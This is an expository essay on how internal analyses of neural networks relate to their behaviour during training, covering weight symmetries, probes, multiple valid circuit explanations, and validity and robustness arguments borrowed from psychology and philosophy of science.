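In lazy learning, a network learns a task through its output weights while its hidden layer barely changes, whereas rich learning reorganises the hidden layer around the task. Someone who examined only the hidden activations of a lazy network would see its behaviour change with almost no change in those activations.

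### The same outputs from different hidden layers

A network's weights can also change without changing its behaviour. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output the same for every input, because the two changes cancel.

Suppose two items have the hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second layer copies these to the output. The vectors are at right angles, so the items look unrelated. If the rows of Q are (1, 2) and (0, 1), the hidden vectors become (1, 0) and (2, 1). Their cosine similarity is now 0.89, so the items look closely related. The new second layer recovers the original outputs by subtracting twice the second number from the first.

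A probe that identified the first item by the size of the first number would now score the second item higher, but a newly trained probe would work perfectly. Researchers who reuse one probe at several checkpoints can therefore get different results from those who train a new one each time, even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

Small initial weights restrict this freedom. Saxe and colleagues show that Q then stays close to a rotation, which preserves the similarities between hidden vectors. When a network's weights are the smallest that solve the task, the matrix of similarities between outputs is the square of the matrix for the hidden layer. Patterns of strength 3 and 1 therefore contribute in the ratio 3 to 1 in the hidden layer and 9 to 1 in the outputs, so the two views contain the same patterns but in different proportions. Networks that started from large random weights learned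 the same outputs without this correspondence.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived the complete set of solutions for two-layer linear networks. Most solutions leave the hidden layer almost unconstrained, so the researchers could choose weights that arranged the hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant. The training data fix the similarities between items only in certain low-norm solutions. The researchers call the representations in these solutions task-specific and the others task-agnostic.

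They then investigated what might favour task-specific representations. Good performance on new data does not, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁. The same is true of tolerance to noise in the inputs. Tolerance to noise in the weights does favour them, because the expected loss then rises with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains the inputs. In the example with two items, Q raises this sum from 4 to 12 without changing the function, so the same noise in the weights would do more damage.

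Braun and colleagues also tested a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They altered its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. They constructed these weights deliberately and did not analyse which solutions ordinary training reaches. Training may well favour small weights, which would make such extreme cases rare.

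Researchers often compare networks by testing how well one network's activity predicts another's. In the linear simulations, this depended more on the types of solution than on whether both networks computed the same function. Similar representations may therefore indicate that both networks have small weights rather than similar behaviour.

### Equal accuracy after different histories

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026), a single-author preprint, provides evidence from ordinary training. Mutlu trained 20 pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten digits, with the same initial weights in each pair. One classifier trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other trained on the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same sequence of batches containing all ten digits.

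Mutlu compared the networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry apart from rotation and overall scale. The difference score was 1 minus the CKA averaged over two layers. A pair counted as matched if both networks were at least 97 percent accurate and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen pairs met this criterion within 10,000 shared updates, with an average difference score of 0.139.

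Longer training did not remove the difference. In five pairs, the score averaged 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000, when accuracies differed by 0.18 points on average. Five pairs are too few to establish that the score rose, but it showed no sign of falling towards zero.

The networks were equally accurate, but after 50,000 updates they gave different answers to 2.9 percent of images. Each got about 1.6 percent wrong, so if both figures come from the same images, the networks made mostly different mistakes. Part of the internal difference may therefore reflect a difference in behaviour. In a separate comparison, changing the activation function lowered the average difference score from 0.155 to 0.115 and disagreement from 2.6 to 1.4 percent, which fits that explanation.

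Mutlu also trained new probes on the hidden activations. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the probes for the two training orders differed in accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. With 50 examples, the probes for one order were 0.58 points more accurate. Both networks contained the information, but it was slightly easier to learn from one of them.

The experiment is good evidence that equally accurate networks can differ internally. It is weaker evidence that networks with identical behaviour can differ internally, which Braun and colleagues show by constructing such networks. A control pair trained with the same task order but differently shuffled data would show how much of the internal difference comes from task order.

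### Several explanations of one network

The Clock and Pizza algorithms show that different networks can solve the same task in different ways. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a single network can have many explanations that pass the usual tests.

In one study, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly when run on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit as a logic gate consistent with its activity. The circuits had about 536 valid interpretations each on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

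The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for groups of units in the network that corresponded to its steps. They then checked whether changing a step had the same effect in the algorithm and the network. Both algorithms they tried passed this test perfectly, and together they could be mapped onto the network in 159 different ways, so even causal interventions did not single out one explanation.

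As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the team trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, up to about four gates. More varied behaviour may rule out more explanations, and XOR, with only four distinct inputs, rules out very few. The problem might therefore be less severe in large models, but nobody can list all their circuits to check. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

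Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters. On a pragmatic view, any explanation is acceptable if it supports accurate predictions and useful interventions. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which are based on different underlying quantities but give identical predictions.

The choice of explanation matters more in studies of training, because different proposed circuits can start working at different steps. Suppose two circuits both reproduce a finished model's answers, but one can do the task by step 2,000 and the other only at step 6,000, when the behaviour appears. A researcher who found the later circuit would report that the two views agree, while one who found the earlier circuit would report a hidden phase of 4,000 steps.

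Checkpoints may also help researchers choose between explanations, because an explanation that must reproduce a model's correct answers and mistakes at 20 checkpoints has many more chances to fail than one tested only at the end of training.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long had to decide what agreement between different measurements shows. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to assess tests of individual differences. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of other traits.

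To check whether different methods agree on the same trait and can tell different traits apart, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* gives parental and peer ratings as examples of methods.

The same reasoning applies to induction heads and copying. Suppose researchers train 20 language models and record when each model develops induction heads, copying, a second internal structure (syntactic attention), and a second ability (grammar). The table gives two invented sets of correlations between these times across the 20 models.

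| Onsets compared | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and copying | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Syntactic attention and grammar | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Induction heads and grammar | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Syntactic attention and copying | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In case A, each internal structure is linked to a particular ability. In case B, some models may learn everything sooner than others. The first row alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases, and most comparisons of onset dates report only one pair of structure and ability.

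The analogy is imperfect because parents and peers rate the same trait, whereas an induction head is a possible cause of copying rather than another measure of it. The head could contribute to copying even if the onsets of the head and of copying correlate weakly, because other mechanisms may also contribute. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* lists a related difficulty in psychology, ambiguous distinctions between traits and methods, among the problems with later statistical versions of the framework.

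### Robustness and independent errors

In "Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination" (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt called a result robust if several independent methods detect it. He argued that such agreement can be valuable because independent methods are unlikely to fail in the same way, but warned that it can be illusory if the methods share a hidden assumption.

Suppose three methods each have a 10 percent chance of reporting a transition that did not occur. If their errors are independent, all three will do so in about 1 of every 1,000 cases. But if a common cause, such as a change in the learning rate, sometimes misleads all three together, they could agree on a false transition in about 50 of every 1,000 cases.

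The modular-addition network shows how a common cause can arise. Restricted loss, which measures progress in the general algorithm, and ordinary test loss are both computed from the network's logits. If the output weights grow, so do all the logits. Suppose the correct answer's logit is higher than the only alternative's by 1 in the full logits and by 0.8 in the restricted ones. Doubling the logits lowers the ordinary loss from 0.31 to 0.13 and the restricted loss from 0.37 to 0.18, although the network's answers and its algorithm are unchanged.

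Shared test questions can cause the same problem even if one measure comes from activations and the other from outputs. Suppose a shortcut is enough to answer 40 of 100 questions. When the network learns it, probe accuracy and answer accuracy may both jump. The measures would then agree on when the network learned the shortcut, rather than the intended ability. Randomly splitting the questions between the two measures would not help, because the shortcut would work on questions in both halves. Researchers would need a second set of questions on which the shortcut fails.

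Internal measures can also appear informative because they vary with something simpler. Truong (2026) examined this in an unreviewed preprint, *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, using transformers that learned addition modulo 97. Truong briefly tripled the weight decay at each checkpoint, measured the effect on later test loss, and treated similar effects as evidence that two checkpoints were in the same training state.

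Within a run, 15 internal measures helped predict how a checkpoint would respond. Truong then used these measures to match checkpoints from different runs, which seemed to improve the matches by 16.1 percent over matching by weight size and loss alone. As a control, he shuffled the internal measures between runs while preserving their statistical relationship to weight size and loss. Thirty percent of the shuffled versions did at least as well as the real measures. The apparent improvement may therefore have come from information that weight size and loss already contained.

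### Mutual manipulability

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for whether a component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour. Changing the component should change the behaviour, and changing the behaviour should change what the component does. Craver called this two-way relationship mutual manipulability. Neuroscientists change the component when they stimulate or damage a brain region, and change the behaviour when they give someone a task and record the region's activity.

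The second condition matters because many parts of a system support everything it does. Disabling a language model's final layer would destroy all of the model's abilities, including copying, but the layer may work in much the same way whether or not a prompt calls for copying.

Induction heads in small models largely meet both conditions. Ablating them reduces in-context learning, and repetition in the prompt changes where they attend. Olsson and colleagues reported both kinds of evidence at successive training checkpoints.

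Applying the test to development requires intervening during training. Smeared keys make induction heads easier to form, and in-context learning appears earlier too. To test the opposite direction, researchers could vary the amount of repetition in the training text, which would change how much the model gains from copying, and see whether the heads form sooner or later. This result would be harder to interpret, because changing the text could affect the heads and the behaviour separately.

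Craver's account faces a similar objection. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that a system's behaviour partly consists of what its components do, so nobody can change the behaviour without also directly changing some component. If they are right, the second condition provides supporting evidence but is not an independent causal test.

### Prediction, intervention and design

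Biderman and colleagues judge understanding by what it enables researchers to do. They propose three abilities, each more demanding than the last:

- Prediction: forecasting a property of a model from its training setup, before the run ends and ideally before it begins.
- Intervention: recognising that a run is heading towards an unwanted result and redirecting it.
- Design: choosing properties in advance and constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them.

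They consider these abilities necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding. For example, someone could try thousands of settings and find a training procedure that works, without knowing why it works.

By these standards, research on induction heads falls well short of a complete account. Dong's method of predicting when the heads will form needs data from the run itself. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to test a causal link, not to correct a run that had gone wrong. The work on syntactic attention in BERT has a similar gap, since it provided no method for producing models with better grammar.

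Biderman and colleagues also answer several objections to their programme. One is that engineers can keep improving models through experiments and benchmarks without a theory. They accept that this has worked, but argue that the improvements are fragile because success at one scale gives limited guidance about the next. Another objection is that networks are too complex, or training too random, for a theory to explain. They point out that thermodynamics and genetics describe random processes well, and that scaling laws already predict a model's final loss from its size and the available computation.

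Some safety researchers argue that preventing harm cannot wait for deeper understanding. Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term fixes are often necessary, but they attribute many recurring failures, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), to reliance on those fixes. Others expect AI systems to automate research, so that people would not need to understand the results. The reply is that automated research could produce better models faster without making their failures easier to predict.

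These replies support the study of training, but they do not show that it has to involve a model's internals. The main example given of successful prediction, scaling laws, uses no internal measurements. A prediction supports a mechanistic explanation only if it improves on predictions made from the training settings and earlier behaviour alone. Li and colleagues made this comparison with their bracket models and found that internal evidence helped only when the settings were unfamiliar.

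The order of the three abilities is also debatable. Chen and colleagues weakened BERT's grammar by penalising syntactic attention, although they had no theory for predicting when grammar would emerge. In Biderman and colleagues' scheme, intervention depends on prediction partly because they define intervention as correcting a run that is heading for a bad result.

### What disagreement can mean

If internal and behavioural findings disagree, one of the measurement methods may be flawed. The information-bottleneck dispute, for example, arose largely from how researchers estimated information.

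Behavioural studies can miss real effects too. Biderman and colleagues report that the Pythia team predicted models would be more likely to memorise text seen late in training. The team's first experiments found no effect of training order, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction.

Truong tested the method's sensitivity by planting a signal of known strength and checking whether the method detected it, and concluded that insensitivity was unlikely to explain the failure to match checkpoints across runs. However, the method detected the planted signal only when it was substantially stronger than the comparable signal in the internal measures, so the method could have missed a real effect as weak as that comparable signal.

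In other cases both findings are correct but concern different things. Induction heads matter more for predicting later text from earlier text than for learning a task from examples, although researchers call both in-context learning. In a lazy network, training changes the output weights but barely changes the hidden activations, so analyses of the two can appear to disagree about what was learned. Describing the behaviour, the test inputs and the part of the network more precisely would remove such disagreements without new experiments.

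The remaining possibility is that the network has an ability that its ordinary outputs do not show. A successful probe is not enough to establish this. In the lazy network, the first layer passes on the pattern strongly before training, so a probe could read it at step 0. But the output weights are zero at that point, and the network cannot express the pattern until it learns them. The probe succeeds because it has been trained to read the pattern from the first layer, which the network has not yet learned to do.

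Eliciting the behaviour without training any new component, as Park and colleagues did by exaggerating their prompts to image generators, is much better evidence.
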